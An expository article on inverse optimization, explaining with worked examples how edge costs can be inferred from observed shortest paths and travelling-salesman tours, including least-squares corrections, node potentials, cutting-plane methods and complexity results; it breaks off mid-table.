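# Inverse optimization: inferring hidden costs from observed routes

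## Routes, costs and the inverse question

Inverse optimization is the branch of mathematical optimization that infers the objectives behind decisions. In an ordinary optimization problem, the costs and constraints are given and the goal is to find the best decision. In the inverse problem, researchers start with an observed decision, assume that it was the best available or close to it, and look for costs that would make it so. The survey *Inverse Optimization* (Chan, Mahmood and Zhu, 2021) mentions routing choices, electricity consumption and medical treatments among the decisions analysed this way.

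In route problems, the unknown costs belong to the individual stretches of a network. Suppose a driver crosses a city by a road that is not the quickest on the map, perhaps because the quicker road has an awkward junction or the driver simply dislikes it. The analyst knows the map and the road taken, but not how the driver weighed the alternatives, and tries to infer a cost for each street that would explain the choice. Zimmermann and Frejinger (2019), in *A tutorial on recursive models for analyzing and predicting path choice behavior*, give two reasons to estimate these costs. They help explain why people travel as they do, and they allow predictions for pairs of places between which nobody has recorded a trip.

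### The forward problem

A graph is a set of points, called nodes, with edges joining some pairs of them. On a road map, the nodes are junctions and the edges are the stretches of road between them. A directed edge allows travel in one direction only, so a two-way street counts as two directed edges. Each edge has an edge cost, a number that the analyst assumes a decision maker assigns to using it. This might be in minutes or euros, or it might be a private mixture of time, tolls and dislike of hills. The letter c stands for the list of all edge costs.

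A path runs from a start node to a destination, and its cost is the sum of the edge costs along it. The shortest path is the one with the lowest cost, which may not be the shortest in kilometres. A travelling-salesman tour visits every node exactly once and returns to where it began, like the route of a delivery van that serves all its customers and drives back to the depot. The travelling-salesman problem is to find the lowest-cost tour.

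One formula covers both. Number the edges, and describe a route by its route vector x, a list with a 1 for every edge that the route uses and a 0 for every edge that it leaves out. Multiply each entry of x by the cost of the same edge and add up the products. The result is the inner product of c and x, written ⟨c, x⟩, and it equals the total cost of the route, because unused edges contribute nothing. If X is the set of allowed routes, the forward problem is:

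minimise ⟨c, x⟩ over all x in X.

Lahoud, Schaffernicht and Stork (2025), in *Inverse Optimization Latent Variable Models for Learning Costs Applied to Route Problems*, write both shortest paths and tours in this form. Only X changes. It is the set of routes between a given start and target for shortest paths, and the set of closed circuits through all the nodes for tours.

A solver is a program that takes c and returns a cheapest route, or one that is nearly cheapest. For paths, a standard choice is Dijkstra's algorithm, which works outwards from the start and settles the nodes in order of their distance from it. It requires costs that are zero or positive. If some loop has a negative total cost, a traveller could keep lowering the cost of the route by going round the loop again, so no cheapest route exists. This is a good reason to rule out negative costs in the inverse problem as well.

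The shortest tour is much harder to find. Twenty cities with a road between every pair allow about 6 × 10¹⁶ different tours, and the problem is NP-hard, so computer scientists do not expect an algorithm that is fast on every large instance. Many programs find a good tour instead of the best one. The Lin–Kernighan heuristic, for example, starts from some tour and keeps exchanging a few of its edges for others as long as this shortens the tour.

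### The inverse problem and a five-edge example

Now suppose that c is unknown and the analyst has observed a route x̂. If x̂ was optimal, then no allowed route was cheaper, so c must satisfy

⟨c, x̂⟩ ≤ ⟨c, x⟩ for every x in X.

The cost vectors that pass this test form the explaining set, which Chan and colleagues call the inverse-feasible set. If there are several observed routes, c must pass the test for each. The inverse problem is to find a member of this set or, if no satisfactory member exists, a cost vector that comes close.

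Each of these inequalities is simple because the routes x̂ and x are known lists of zeros and ones, so the unknown costs appear only in sums and differences. But there are many inequalities, one for every alternative route. Early work compared the observed solution with every alternative in this way, as Chan and colleagues recount, and a lot of later work went into finding equivalent but more compact conditions.

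A small graph illustrates the inequalities and can be checked by hand. A traveller is going from s to t. One road leads through a, another leads through b, and a one-way road runs from a to b, so there are three possible routes. The analyst starts with estimates of the five edge costs, called prior costs, which could be travel times in minutes. They are 3 for s→a, 4 for a→t, 2 for s→b, 3 for b→t and 2 for a→b. In that order, they form the prior cost vector (3, 4, 2, 3, 2).

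| Route | Route vector x | Total at prior costs |
|---|---|---|
| s-a-t | (1, 1, 0, 0, 0) | 3 + 4 = 7 |
| s-b-t | (0, 0, 1, 1, 0) | 2 + 3 = 5 |
| s-a-b-t | (1, 0, 0, 1, 1) | 3 + 2 + 3 = 8 |

At these costs a solver returns s-b-t. The traveller takes s-a-t. If that choice was optimal for the traveller, the true costs must satisfy two inequalities, one for each rejected route:

- c(s→a) + c(a→t) ≤ c(s→b) + c(b→t)
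- c(a→t) ≤ c(a→b) + c(b→t)

The lower inequality comes from comparing s-a-t with s-a-b-t. Both routes begin with s→a, so its cost cancels and the comparison gives no information about that edge. The prior costs satisfy this inequality, since 4 is less than 2 + 3. They violate the upper one, which would require 7 to be at most 5, so the costs of its four edges have to change by 2 in total.

The data don't determine which edge costs should change. The analyst could lower the cost of both edges through a by 1, which gives (2, 3, 2, 3, 2), or raise the cost of both edges through b by 1, which gives (3, 4, 3, 4, 2). Either change makes s-a-t tie with s-b-t for the lowest cost, so choosing s-a-t becomes optimal. But the first change describes a traveller who likes the road through a, and the second describes one who avoids the road through b. If the city built a direct road from s to t at a cost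 of 6, the first traveller would keep using the road through a, which costs 5, and the second would switch to the new road, because the old route costs 7.

### Why the answer is never unique

The explaining set always contains some useless members. If every edge cost is zero, all three routes cost nothing, so s-a-t costs no more than the others and both inequalities hold. These costs would explain s-b-t or any other observation equally well, so they give no prediction. Zattoni Scroccaro, Atasoy and Mohajerin Esfahani (2023), in *Learning in Inverse Optimization*, exclude this answer from the search for that reason.

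Rescaling causes a milder problem. Multiplying (2, 3, 2, 3, 2) by ten changes the route costs from 5, 5 and 7 to 50, 50 and 70, but their order and the traveller's best choice stay the same. Observed routes can therefore determine at most the relative costs, unless the analyst knows one of the costs in minutes or money from another source. The explaining set is a cone, meaning that if it contains a vector, it contains the whole ray from zero through that vector.

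A potential shift, which moves cost between the edges entering a node and the edges leaving it, also preserves the ranking of paths between two fixed nodes. The two repairs above, (2, 3, 2, 3, 2) and (3, 4, 3, 4, 2), are not multiples of each other, so the cone contains more than one ray.

Observing the same route again does not narrow the range of possible costs. If the traveller makes the same trip a hundred times and always takes s-a-t, the analyst obtains the same two inequalities each time. In *Pooled Inverse Optimization*, Ahmadi, Ganjkhanloo and Ghobadi (2026) prove a general version of this for linear programs, and the shortest-path problem can be written as one. If the unknown costs come from a continuous probability distribution and the feasible set is bounded, the optimal decision is unique with probability one. The costs that make it optimal then form a full-dimensional cone,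 so from a point inside the cone one can change every cost a little, in any direction, and the decision remains optimal. The cone depends only on the decision, so observing that decision again does not shrink it.

Suppose the same traveller also makes a different trip, from s to b, and drives there directly instead of passing through a. That choice adds the inequality c(s→b) ≤ c(s→a) + c(a→b), which does not follow from the other two, so it removes part of the cone. However many such trips we observe, all-zero costs still satisfy every inequality of this kind, and so does any positive multiple of costs that satisfy them.

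### Choosing one explanation

To get a single answer, the analyst has to add information that the routes do not contain. A common method is to choose, among all cost vectors that explain the observation, the one nearest to an initial estimate, called the prior costs. Burton and Toint (1992) did this for paths in *On an instance of the inverse shortest paths problem*, and Ahuja and Orlin (2001) built a specified cost vector into their general definition of the inverse problem in *Inverse Optimization*. The prior sets the scale and normally keeps the answer away from zero. It also strongly influences the result, because an edge that appears in no binding inequality keeps its prior cost, however wrong that cost was. Zimmermann and Frejinger consider this method reasonable in some applications, and cite the study of earthquakes, where geologists have rough estimates of how fast seismic waves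 cross each zone of rock and want to correct them using arrival times.

Without a trustworthy prior, the analyst can fix the scale, for instance by requiring the costs to be non-negative and to sum to 1. This excludes the zero vector and picks one point from each ray, which loses nothing because positive multiples of a cost vector lead to the same routes. But it does not by itself give a single answer, and for tours it still allows useless costs. If every edge costs the same, all tours of the same nodes tie, because they have the same number of edges. The analyst therefore needs another rule for choosing within the cone of costs that explain the observed routes. Zattoni Scroccaro and colleagues propose the incenter, the direction furthest in angle from the cone's boundary. Small changes in the data are then less likely to leave the chosen costs outside the cone.

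A third remedy is to assume a form for the costs. For example, each edge cost could be its travel time plus a penalty k if the road is steep, with the same k everywhere. This reduces the five unknown costs to one, and the estimate of k would also apply to steep roads that the traveller has never used. If s→b is the only steep edge, the upper inequality becomes 7 ≤ 5 + k, and every k of at least 2 explains the choice. However, the assumed form may be false. If the only steep edge is a→b, the penalty does not apply to s-b-t, the inequality stays at 7 ≤ 5, and no value of k explains the traveller's choice.

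### Exact fit and penalised misfit

An analyst who meets such a failure can change the model or tolerate some error. Chan and colleagues divide the whole field along this line. In what they call classical inverse optimization, the observed decisions must be exactly optimal. The analyst minimises some function h(c), most often the distance from the prior costs, over the vectors that lie in the explaining set of every observation. In data-driven inverse optimization the requirement becomes a penalty. For N observed routes the problem is then

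minimise κ·h(c) + (1/N) × (sum of the misfits of the N routes),

where the number κ sets how much weight the preference for, say, staying near the prior has against fitting the routes.

One measure of misfit is the extra cost of the observed route over the cheapest one, which is 7 − 5 = 2 for s-a-t at the prior costs. Dividing all costs by ten would reduce this to 0.2 without improving any prediction, and here too the zero vector would remove the misfit entirely, so the scale still has to be fixed. A relative measure avoids this rescaling problem because s-a-t costs 40% more than the cheapest route whatever the units. Other measures compare the routes by the edges in which they differ.

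The distinction matters even for ordinary behaviour, such as a traveller taking s-a-t on Monday and s-b-t on Tuesday. The exact problem allows only costs at which the two routes tie, and by the result of Ahmadi and colleagues, costs drawn from a continuous distribution would almost never produce a tie. The data-driven problem can keep the prior costs and accept a misfit of 2 for Monday and none for Tuesday, an average of 1, if changing the costs would carry a heavier penalty. Whether that is the better account depends on why the trips differ. Zimmermann and Frejinger point to measurement error and to decision makers who seem inconsistent. They also distinguish two aims. Any costs that reproduce the routes will serve someone who only wants good predictions, but someone who believes in a true cost function wants estimates that approach it as data accumulate, which can happen only if the data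 determine that function.

Exact fit is still useful in design, where the aim is to bring about a decision. A planner who knows that drivers follow the prior costs and wants them to take s-a-t can solve the exact problem to find a toll. A toll of 2 on s→b makes the two routes cost the same, and any higher toll makes s-a-t strictly cheaper.

### The same question for sequential decisions

Computer scientists have studied a closely related problem using Markov decision processes, which model choices made one after another. A Markov decision process consists of states, the actions available in each state, the probabilities with which an action leads to each next state, and a reward for each step. Future rewards may count for less than immediate ones. A shortest-path problem is a special case in which the nodes are the states, taking an edge is an action that always leads to the node at its end,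 the reward is minus the edge cost, and the process stops at the destination. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) means inferring the reward function of a Markov decision process from observed behaviour, so on a road network it also means inferring the costs behind the routes. It has the same useless answer, since a reward of zero everywhere makes all behaviour optimal. According to Chan and colleagues, the two literatures nevertheless developed in parallel, with little exchange between them.

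## City road networks: making observed paths shortest

Road planners usually assume that drivers take the shortest route, and they have their own figures for what each street costs in time or money. But drivers judge the cost of a route in complicated ways, and their judgment often differs from the planners' figure. Burton and Toint, mathematicians at the University of Namur in Belgium, proposed using a few routes that drivers actually take to correct the planners' costs. Their method changes the costs as little as possible while making those routes the shortest. They described it in a 1989 report that became their 1992 paper, and they knew of no earlier method designed for the problem.

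Their second application is the study of earthquakes. An edge cost is the time a seismic wave takes to pass from one cell of rock to the next, and the first wave to reach a measuring station has followed the fastest path. The 1992 method suits earthquakes less well than roads because it needs to know the path, and a station records when a wave arrived but not which cells it crossed.

### The least-squares program

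Let c̄ stand for the prior costs, which here are the planners' figures. The program is:

minimise ½ Σ (cᵢ − c̄ᵢ)² over all edges i,

subject to cᵢ ≥ 0 for every edge, and to the condition that each observed path costs no more than any other path between the same two nodes.

This is a quadratic program, meaning it minimises a quadratic function under linear constraints. The cost vectors that satisfy the constraints form a convex set, so the point halfway between any two of them also satisfies the constraints. Exactly one point in such a set is nearest to c̄, so the program has a single solution, although the routes alone never determine a single set of costs. A solution exists for any observations because all-zero costs satisfy every constraint.

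In the five-edge example, changing any of four edges can help close the gap of 2 between s-a-t and the cheaper s-b-t. Changing one edge by 2 gives a sum of squares of 4, changing two by 1 each gives 2, and changing all four by 0.5 each gives 1. So s→a falls to 2.5 and a→t to 3.5, while s→b rises to 2.5 and b→t to 3.5. The edge a→b stays at 2 because it is on neither path.

Both routes now cost 6. The program stops once no other route is cheaper than the observed path, so it typically ends in a tie, and a solver run on the new costs may still return s-b-t. To make s-a-t the only shortest path, an analyst has to require a margin. If s-b-t must cost at least 1 more than s-a-t, each of the four edge costs changes by 0.75, which brings s-a-t to 5.5 and s-b-t to 6.5.

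The even split results from minimising squared changes, not from the data. If the analyst minimises the sum of absolute changes instead, the minimum is 2, and those 2 units can be divided among the four edges in any way, provided that costs only fall on the edges through a and only rise on the edges through b. One optimal solution lowers s→a from 3 to 1 and changes nothing else. Least squares suits an analyst who thinks all the prior costs are slightly off. Someone who suspects one badly misjudged street has more reason to use absolute changes, which penalise a single large correction less heavily.

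### Searching for the constraints that fail

The five-edge graph has only two rival routes, but a driver who passes twenty forks in a row, each with two roads to the next, has 2²⁰ possible routes, more than a million. The observed path must be at least as short as every one of them. Because the number of these constraints can grow exponentially with the size of the graph, Burton and Toint never list them all.

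They adapted Goldfarb and Idnani's method for quadratic programs. It starts at the prior costs, ignoring all the constraints. It then finds a violated constraint and moves to the nearest costs that satisfy it with equality. Each further round adds another violated constraint to a working list, and sometimes drops an earlier one that no longer matters. The sum of squares rises along the way, and the search ends when the costs satisfy every constraint.

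Ordinary shortest-path computations are enough to find a violated constraint. For each observed path, a solver computes the shortest paths from its origin to all the nodes along it. If the shortest path enters a node v from a different neighbour than the observed path does, following both paths back from v leads to the nearest node w that they share. The two branches between w and v form what Burton and Toint call an island. Its positive shore is the shortest branch, its negative shore is the observed branch, and its excess is the cost of the positive shore minus the cost of the negative one. A negative excess means that a constraint is violated.

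Their example network has eight nodes in two rows, v1 to v4 above v5 to v8, and thirteen directed edges with costs 1 to 13. One observed path, v1-v2-v6-v7-v8, costs 1 + 5 + 12 + 13 = 31. The shortest path, v1-v2-v3-v4-v8, costs 1 + 2 + 3 + 7 = 13. The two paths separate at v2 and meet again at v8, so the excess is (2 + 3 + 7) − (5 + 12 + 13) = −18. A second observed path, v5-v6-v7-v4, costs 33, while v5-v2-v3-v4 costs 13, so the excess is −20.

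Burton and Toint's program takes the most negative excess first. To balance the second island, it spreads the 20 over six edges, raising the costs of three and lowering the costs of the other three by 3⅓ each. This also reduces the other shortfall from 18 to 8, because the islands share two edges on their positive shores and one on their negative shores. The next round balances both islands together, after which all constraints hold. The observed paths then cost about 23.2 and 23.9, each the same as its rival, and the four edges that belong to neither island keep their prior costs.

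The paper reports seven tests of the method. In the table, a binding constraint is one that holds with equality at the solution.

| Graph | Nodes | Edges | Prescribed paths | Iterations | Constraints dropped | Binding at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| City 1 | 246 | 351 | 245 | 35 | 2 | 32 |
| City 1 | 246 | 351 | 600 | 77 | 17 | 59 |
| City 1 | 246 | 351 | 6,724 | 167 | 34 | 132 |
| City 2 | 822 | 1,447 | 821 | 246 | 55 | 190 |
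| City 2 | 822 | 1,447 | 6,806 | 468 | 238 | 229 |
| Random | 500 | 1,469 | 100 | 436 | 54 | 381 |
| Grid | 3,600 | 7,063 | 650 | 171 | 8 | 162 |

In the third test, 132 binding constraints were enough to make 6,724 paths shortest, so most of the paths added no requirements beyond those the others already imposed. Burton and Toint observe that the algorithm rarely adds a constraint only to drop it later. This holds for six of the tests, but in the larger test on the second city the algorithm dropped more constraints than it kept.

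Burton and Toint generated the paths in these tests by rules, such as taking all paths from one group of nodes to another, rather than recording drivers' routes. The results therefore show that the computation is manageable on a city-sized graph, but they give no evidence on whether the corrected costs resemble those drivers perceive or would predict trips outside the data.

### From rival paths to node potentials

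While the paper was with its referees, Stephen Vavasis sent Burton and Toint a formulation that needs no rival paths at all. It adds an unknown w(i, j) for every pair of nodes, to stand for the shortest distance from i to j, and imposes three conditions:

- w(i, i) = 0 for every node i;
- w(i, j) ≤ w(i, k) + c(k→j) for every node i and every edge k→j;
- w(i, q) is at least the cost of the observed path from i to q, if there is one.

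The conditions on nodes and edges prevent w(i, j) from exceeding the cost of any path from i to j. The condition on observed paths ensures that each observed path costs no more than any other path between the same two nodes. A graph with n nodes and m edges has at most mn edge conditions, so an interior-point algorithm, a standard method for large convex programs, can solve the problem in polynomial time. Burton and Toint doubted that this approach would be efficient in practice. The problem for their first city has up to 86,346 edge conditions and 60,516 extra unknowns.

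If all the observed paths start at s, only the distances from s matter, and one number per node is enough. These numbers are called node potentials, and Ahuja and Orlin reach them from a more general direction. Every linear program has a dual, a second program whose unknowns attach a price to each constraint of the original. By a rule known as complementary slackness, a solution is optimal exactly when some set of prices satisfies the dual constraints and leaves no slack in those that correspond to the parts the solution uses. For a path from s to t, the prices are potentials π, and the rule becomes:

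π(j) − π(i) ≤ c(i→j) for every edge, with equality on the edges of the observed path.

Adding these inequalities along any route shows that the route costs at least π(t) − π(s). The observed path costs exactly π(t) − π(s), so no route is cheaper.

The least-squares costs of the five-edge example pass this test with potentials 0, 2.5, 2.5 and 6 at s, a, b and t. The potential differences along s→a and a→t are 2.5 and 3.5, which equal the costs of those edges. The differences along s→b and b→t also equal the edge costs, so the paths s-a-t and s-b-t tie. The difference along a→b is 0, below its cost of 2. No potentials would work at the prior costs, because equality along s-a-t would put t at 7, while the edges through b limit it to 5.

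The unknown costs and potentials appear in these conditions only in sums and differences, so the conditions are linear. An absolute change can also be put in linear form by writing it as the sum of a nonnegative increase and a nonnegative decrease. Ahuja and Orlin conclude that the inverse of a linear program is itself a linear program when the aim is to minimise either the total absolute change or the largest change on any edge. In the example, four edges have to share a gap of 2, so the largest change must be at least 0.5, and the least-squares costs achieve this minimum.

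To minimize total absolute change for one observed path, a single shortest-path run is enough. The distances from s serve as potentials: 0, 3, 2 and 5 at s, a, b and t. The cost of each edge on the observed path then falls by its reduced cost, the amount by which its cost exceeds the difference in potential between its endpoints. That amount is 0 for s→a and 4 − (5 − 3) = 2 for a→t, so the cost of a→t falls from 4 to 2 and no other cost changes.

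The method is fast, but it puts the whole correction on a→t, and nothing in the data justifies that choice. If the solver had measured distances to t instead of from s, the correction would have fallen on s→a. The method can also produce negative costs. If the traveller had taken s-a-b-t, the same calculation would have set a→b to −1. Heuberger's survey of the early literature, *Inverse Combinatorial Optimization*, cites a slower algorithm by Hu and Liu that rules out negative costs.

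Ahuja and Orlin's most general result shows that, under mild conditions, the inverse problem can be solved in polynomial time whenever the forward problem can. This holds for both measures of change. The guarantee doesn't extend to tours, because no polynomial-time algorithm is known for the forward problem.

### All the costs that explain a path

Each of these methods picks one point from the explaining set. Xu and Zhang (1995), in *An inverse problem of the weighted shortest path problem*, described the whole set for a given path. It is a polyhedral cone, meaning a cone with finitely many flat sides, and every member is a sum of the cone's extreme directions with non-negative weights.

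As Heuberger explains, some of these directions put a cost of 1 on a single edge that the observed path does not use, and 0 everywhere else. The rest come from minimal cuts, which are sets of edges that block every route from s to t when removed and contain no unnecessary edge. Every minimal cut that the observed path crosses exactly once gives a direction, with a cost of 1 on the edges of the cut.

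Adding the same amount to the cost of every edge in a cut of this kind never puts the observed route at a disadvantage, because every route crosses the cut at least once and the observed route crosses it only once. Raising the cost of an unused edge doesn't either. For s-a-t there are three unused edges and four suitable cuts. The least-squares solution is 2.5 times the cut around s (s→a and s→b), plus 3.5 times the cut around t (a→t and b→t), plus 2 for a→b alone.

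### Linked costs, missing routes and other complications

The 1992 program lets each edge cost change independently, which is not always sensible in a city. In Heuberger's example, a road model represents a junction with traffic lights by several edges, one for each possible turn, and their costs all depend on the same cycle of lights. Burton and Toint (1994), in *On the use of an inverse shortest paths algorithm*, extended their method to such correlated costs. They group the edges into classes, and each edge's cost is a fixed multiple of a number shared by its class. The problem is still a quadratic program, and a version of the same algorithm solves it.

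Linking the edges can change the answer considerably. Suppose that s→a and b→t, which both have a prior cost of 3, are the same type of road and must keep equal costs. Their costs cancel when s-a-t is compared with s-b-t, so changing them doesn't alter the difference between the two routes. The whole correction must therefore come from the other two edges, and a→t falls to 3 while s→b rises to 3. If the analyst has put the wrong edges in the same class, the resulting error appears in the costs of edges outside that class.

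The problem is much harder when the analyst knows how long a trip took but not which route it followed, as with the seismic waves. The cheapest path from s to t costs at most 4 if s-a-t or any other route costs at most 4, and the set of costs that satisfy this condition is not convex. For example, the costs (2, 2, 5, 5, 2) satisfy it through s-a-t, and (5, 5, 2, 2, 2) satisfy it through s-b-t. Halfway between them, at (3.5, 3.5, 3.5, 3.5, 2), both routes cost 7 and the condition fails.

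Burton, Toint and a co-author proved in 1997 that finding the smallest change of costs under such upper bounds is NP-hard. They settled for an algorithm that finds a local optimum, with the 1992 method as a subroutine. The problem is also hard when exact times are given instead of upper bounds. Heuberger reports that Fekete and colleagues, who had in mind trip times from vehicle tachographs, showed that deciding whether any non-negative costs reproduce the times is NP-complete. On directed graphs, this is true even with only three pairs of origins and destinations.

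An analyst who knows both the route and its total cost can use the polynomial-time algorithm in *Restricted inverse optimal value problem on linear programming under weighted l₁ norm* (2023), which makes a given path shortest at a prescribed total cost with the smallest weighted sum of absolute changes to the edge costs. In the five-edge example, if s-a-t costs the traveller 5, the smallest correction lowers the costs of the edges through a, and if it costs 7, the smallest correction raises the costs of the edges through b. A reliable measurement of the total can therefore show whether the traveller likes the road through a or avoids the road through b, provided that the prior costs are roughly right.

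Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) study a related pricing problem in *The Restricted Inverse Optimal Value Problem on Shortest Path under l∞ Norm*. A network provider must price an emergency route at exactly D and every other route at D or more, while keeping the largest weighted price change on any link as small as possible. On trees, where only one path leads from the root to each end point, they solve the problem in time proportional to n log n. They also cite an older result that making a given path shortest is NP-hard if each altered edge adds a fixed amount to the measure of change, however small the alteration.

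In telecommunication networks, the operator sets the length of each link and routers compute the shortest paths. Each planned path must be the only shortest one, since a router could otherwise choose a different path of equal length. The lengths must also be small whole numbers; under the routing protocol RIP, no path may be longer than 15. Without a limit on size, linear programming can determine in polynomial time whether suitable lengths exist. *Inapproximability Results for the Inverse Shortest Paths Problem with Integer Lengths* (Bley, 2005) proves that, with the limit, it is NP-hard even to keep the longest path within a factor of less than 8/7 of its minimum. The proof starts from a known hard problem about partitioning a set and builds a network for each instance. The longest path in that network can be 7 if a partition exists and must be at least 8 if not, so an algorithm with a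 better guarantee than 8/7 could solve the partition problem.

Sometimes the analyst sees only part of a route, for instance because a camera recorded the car on one street. Buchheim and Duer (2026), in *On the feasibility of generalized inverse linear programs*, report that Ley and Merkert recently proved that for a version of this problem on directed graphs, it is NP-hard even to decide whether a solution exists. Buchheim and Duer themselves study linear programs in which the unknown parameters may affect the constraints as well as the costs. When the constraints are equations in non-negative variables and the analyst has observed the complete solution, the feasibility question remains tractable, because the solution determines which dual constraints must hold with equality. When the analyst knows only some entries of the solution, the question is NP-complete, even if just one entry is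 known.

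## One observed tour: the inverse travelling salesman problem

The inverse travelling salesman problem is to find the smallest change to the prior road costs that makes one observed tour the cheapest. For a path, we can use node potentials to check whether any alternative is cheaper without listing them all. Tours have no equally convenient test, but with four cities it is easy to compare the observed tour with every alternative.

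### Four cities, three tours

Suppose a road joins every pair of the cities A, B, C and D, with the same cost in both directions. The prior costs are 3 for AB, 5 for BC, 4 for CD, 7 for DA, 4 for AC and 6 for BD, which add up to 29. If we ignore the starting point and the direction of travel, only three tours exist. Each uses four roads and omits two that have no city in common.

| Tour | Omitted roads | Cost of omitted roads | Cost of tour |
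|---|---|---|---|
| ABCD | AC, BD | 4 + 6 = 10 | 19 |
| ABDC | BC, DA | 5 + 7 = 12 | 17 |
| ACBD | AB, CD | 3 + 4 = 7 | 22 |

A tour costs 29 minus the roads it omits, so the cheapest tour is the one that omits the most expensive pair. If AB also stands for the cost of the road AB, and so on, then ABCD is optimal exactly when

AC + BD ≥ AB + CD and AC + BD ≥ BC + DA.

Suppose that a driver takes ABCD. At the prior costs, AC + BD is 10, which is more than AB + CD (7) but 2 less than BC + DA (12). The smallest total absolute change that makes ABCD optimal is therefore 2. As in the five-edge example, least squares spreads the change evenly, raising AC and BD by 0.5 each and lowering BC and DA by 0.5 each. ABCD and ABDC then both cost 18.

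These conditions contain only the sums of pairs, so the tour doesn't determine how the cost of 10 is divided between AC and BD. It also doesn't show whether the same amount has been added to every road at one city, because that would raise the cost of every tour equally.

Suppose the costs are straight-line distances and the cities A, B, C and D are the corners of a convex quadrilateral, in that order. The diagonals AC and BD are together longer than either pair of opposite sides, so the tour around the outside is the shortest. A driver whose route crosses itself either cares about something other than distance or has not found the shortest tour.

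### Why this does not scale

With n cities there are (n − 1)!/2 tours, or 60 for six cities and 181,440 for ten. Burton and Toint's fast search for violated constraints can't be used for tours. Node potentials can't be used either, because they require describing all the allowed routes with a manageable number of linear constraints, and no such description exists for tours.

An analyst could use a looser description, such as one that only requires two chosen roads at each city. With six cities, two separate triangles would satisfy it. The analyst would then need costs that make the observed tour no more expensive than such a pair of triangles, which no van could drive as one circuit. These costs would explain the tour, but the change may be much larger than necessary. Bodur, Chan and Zhu, in *Inverse Mixed Integer Optimization*, show that this error has no upper limit for integer programs,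 optimization problems where some unknowns must be whole numbers. Finding a tour is one such problem because a driver either uses a road or doesn't. In one of their examples, the loose description leaves all-zero costs as the only explanation, although the true explaining set contains many others.

Checking a proposed answer is also hard. One cheaper tour is enough to show that a tour is not optimal, but there is no known kind of short proof that works for every optimal tour.

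### Adding rival tours one at a time

The cutting-plane method avoids the full list by adding a rival only when it turns out to matter. Lizhi Wang proposed it for inverse integer programs in *Cutting plane algorithms for the inverse mixed integer linear programming problem* (2009). Heuberger describes an earlier procedure by Yang and Zhang that works on the dual of the same problem and also calls the forward solver repeatedly. For a tour, the steps are:

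1. Start with the prior costs and an empty list of rivals.
2. Solve the forward problem at the current costs.
3. If no tour is cheaper than the observed one, stop.
4. Otherwise, add the cheaper tour to the list. Find the costs nearest to the prior at which the observed tour costs no more than any tour on the list, and go back to step 2.

If the analyst measures nearness by total absolute change, step 4 is a linear program. Each round adds a new tour, and there are finitely many tours, so the loop must end. The final change is the smallest possible, because adding the remaining constraints could not make it smaller.

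*Integral Inverse Optimization Problems* (Ley and Merkert, 2026) illustrates the loop with an example of six cities connected by ten roads. The prior costs are ab 3, bc 3, cd 4, de 4, ef 1, fa 4, ac 1, bd 2, bf 2 and ce 2. These roads allow five tours. The observed tour, abcdef, costs 19, and the other four all cost less.

| Rival | Roads added | Roads dropped | Prior cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| abfedc | ac, bf | bc, fa | 15 |
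| acbdef | ac, bd | ab, cd | 15 |
| acedbf | ac, bd, bf, ce | ab, bc, cd, ef | 15 |
| abdcef | bd, ce | bc, de | 16 |

(The paper prints 14 for abdcef, but the road costs add up to 16.)

Three rivals tie at 15. Suppose the solver returns abfedc. Closing its gap of 4 with the observed tour takes a total change of 4, and the analyst can do this by, for instance, raising ac from 1 to 5. The cheapest tour is now abdcef, so the analyst adds it to the list. A total change of 4 from the original costs is still enough for both rivals if the analyst lowers bc by 3 and raises ac by 1. But acbdef uses both roads, so it now costs 13, while the observed tour costs 16.

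With all three rivals on the list, the best correction lowers bc by 1.5, raises ac by 2.5 and raises bd by 1.5, a total change of 5.5. The observed tour and the three rivals then each cost 17.5. The remaining tour, acedbf, costs 19 and never has to be added to the list.

No smaller total change would work. At the prior costs, the gaps for the three listed rivals are 4, 4 and 3, for a total of 11. Changing the cost of bc, ac or bd by 1 reduces two of the gaps by 1 each, and changing any other road's cost by 1 reduces at most one. Closing all three gaps therefore takes a total change of at least half of 11, or 5.5.

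If costs can change only by whole numbers, as with tolls in whole euros, the smallest total is 6. For shortest paths, Ley and Merkert prove that this restriction does not increase the smallest total when the prior costs are whole numbers.

### Searching near the observed tour

Each round of the loop requires solving a hard forward problem. When Bodur and colleagues tested the basic method on large integer programs, it did not produce any constraints within an hour in more than a quarter of the cases.

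Their improvement uses the fact that the constraint from a rival x depends only on the direction from the observed solution x̂ to x. A rival close to x̂ can therefore give the same constraint as a distant one, or a more useful one, and may be much easier to find. They first search a trust region, which contains only solutions whose entries differ from those of x̂ by at most p in total. Two different tours differ in at least four entries of their route vectors, because changing one into the other replaces at least two roads with two others. At p = 4, the rivals in the region are exactly the tours that replace two roads of x̂. The three rivals that determined the answer in the six-city example were all of this kind.

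The region starts at p = 1 and doubles in size when it contains no more violated constraints. The method also searches the whole set of solutions at regular intervals, and must do so at the end, because a solution outside the region could still cost less than the observed tour.

Each search can also stop before finding the lowest-cost solution, because any solution with a lower cost than x̂ gives a valid constraint. After five seconds, the solver returns the best such solution it has found or, if it has found none, continues until it finds one.

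Bodur and colleagues took 73 problems with up to 11,700 variables from MIPLIB 2017, a standard library of integer programs. They produced three target solutions for each problem by solving it with random costs, then looked for the smallest change to the original costs that would make each target optimal. Each of the 219 cases had a one-hour limit.

| Method | Cases solved out of 219 |
|---|---|
| Basic cutting planes | 66 |
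| With trust regions | 99 |
| With early stopping | 107 |
| With both | 134 |
| With both, and a random choice of which variables may change | 136 |

The two best versions each solved 66 cases in 2.5% of the time the basic method needed to solve that many. In one case, the search ran out of time after 4,567 rounds with early stopping alone, but finished after 990 rounds and about two minutes when trust regions were added. None of the methods solved the other 83 cases, often because the full search became too slow.

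The test problems came from areas such as scheduling, production and bin packing, so the results don't show how many cities the method could handle. Random targets may also be a harsher test than real tours. A driver's tour is probably close to optimal under sensible prior costs, so fewer rival tours should matter.

### How hard is the inverse problem?

Ahuja and Orlin's guarantee covers only easy forward problems. In *On the Complexity of Inverse Mixed Integer Linear Optimization*, Bulut and Ralphs (2021) determined the complexity of the inverse problem when the forward problem is a general integer program.

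Complexity theory classifies questions with a yes-or-no answer. The class P contains those that a computer can answer in polynomial time. A question is in NP if every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time, and in coNP if every "no" has one. "Is there a tour that costs at most 100?" is in NP, because such a tour is the proof. "Do all tours cost at least 100?" is in coNP, because one cheaper tour proves that the answer is no. "Does the cheapest tour cost exactly 100?" combines these two questions, which puts it in a class called Dᴾ. A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and every other problem in the class translates into it in polynomial time, so it is among the hardest in the class.

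Bulut and Ralphs found that NP and coNP trade places in the inverse problem.

| Question | Forward problem: lowest cost | Inverse problem: smallest change |
|---|---|---|
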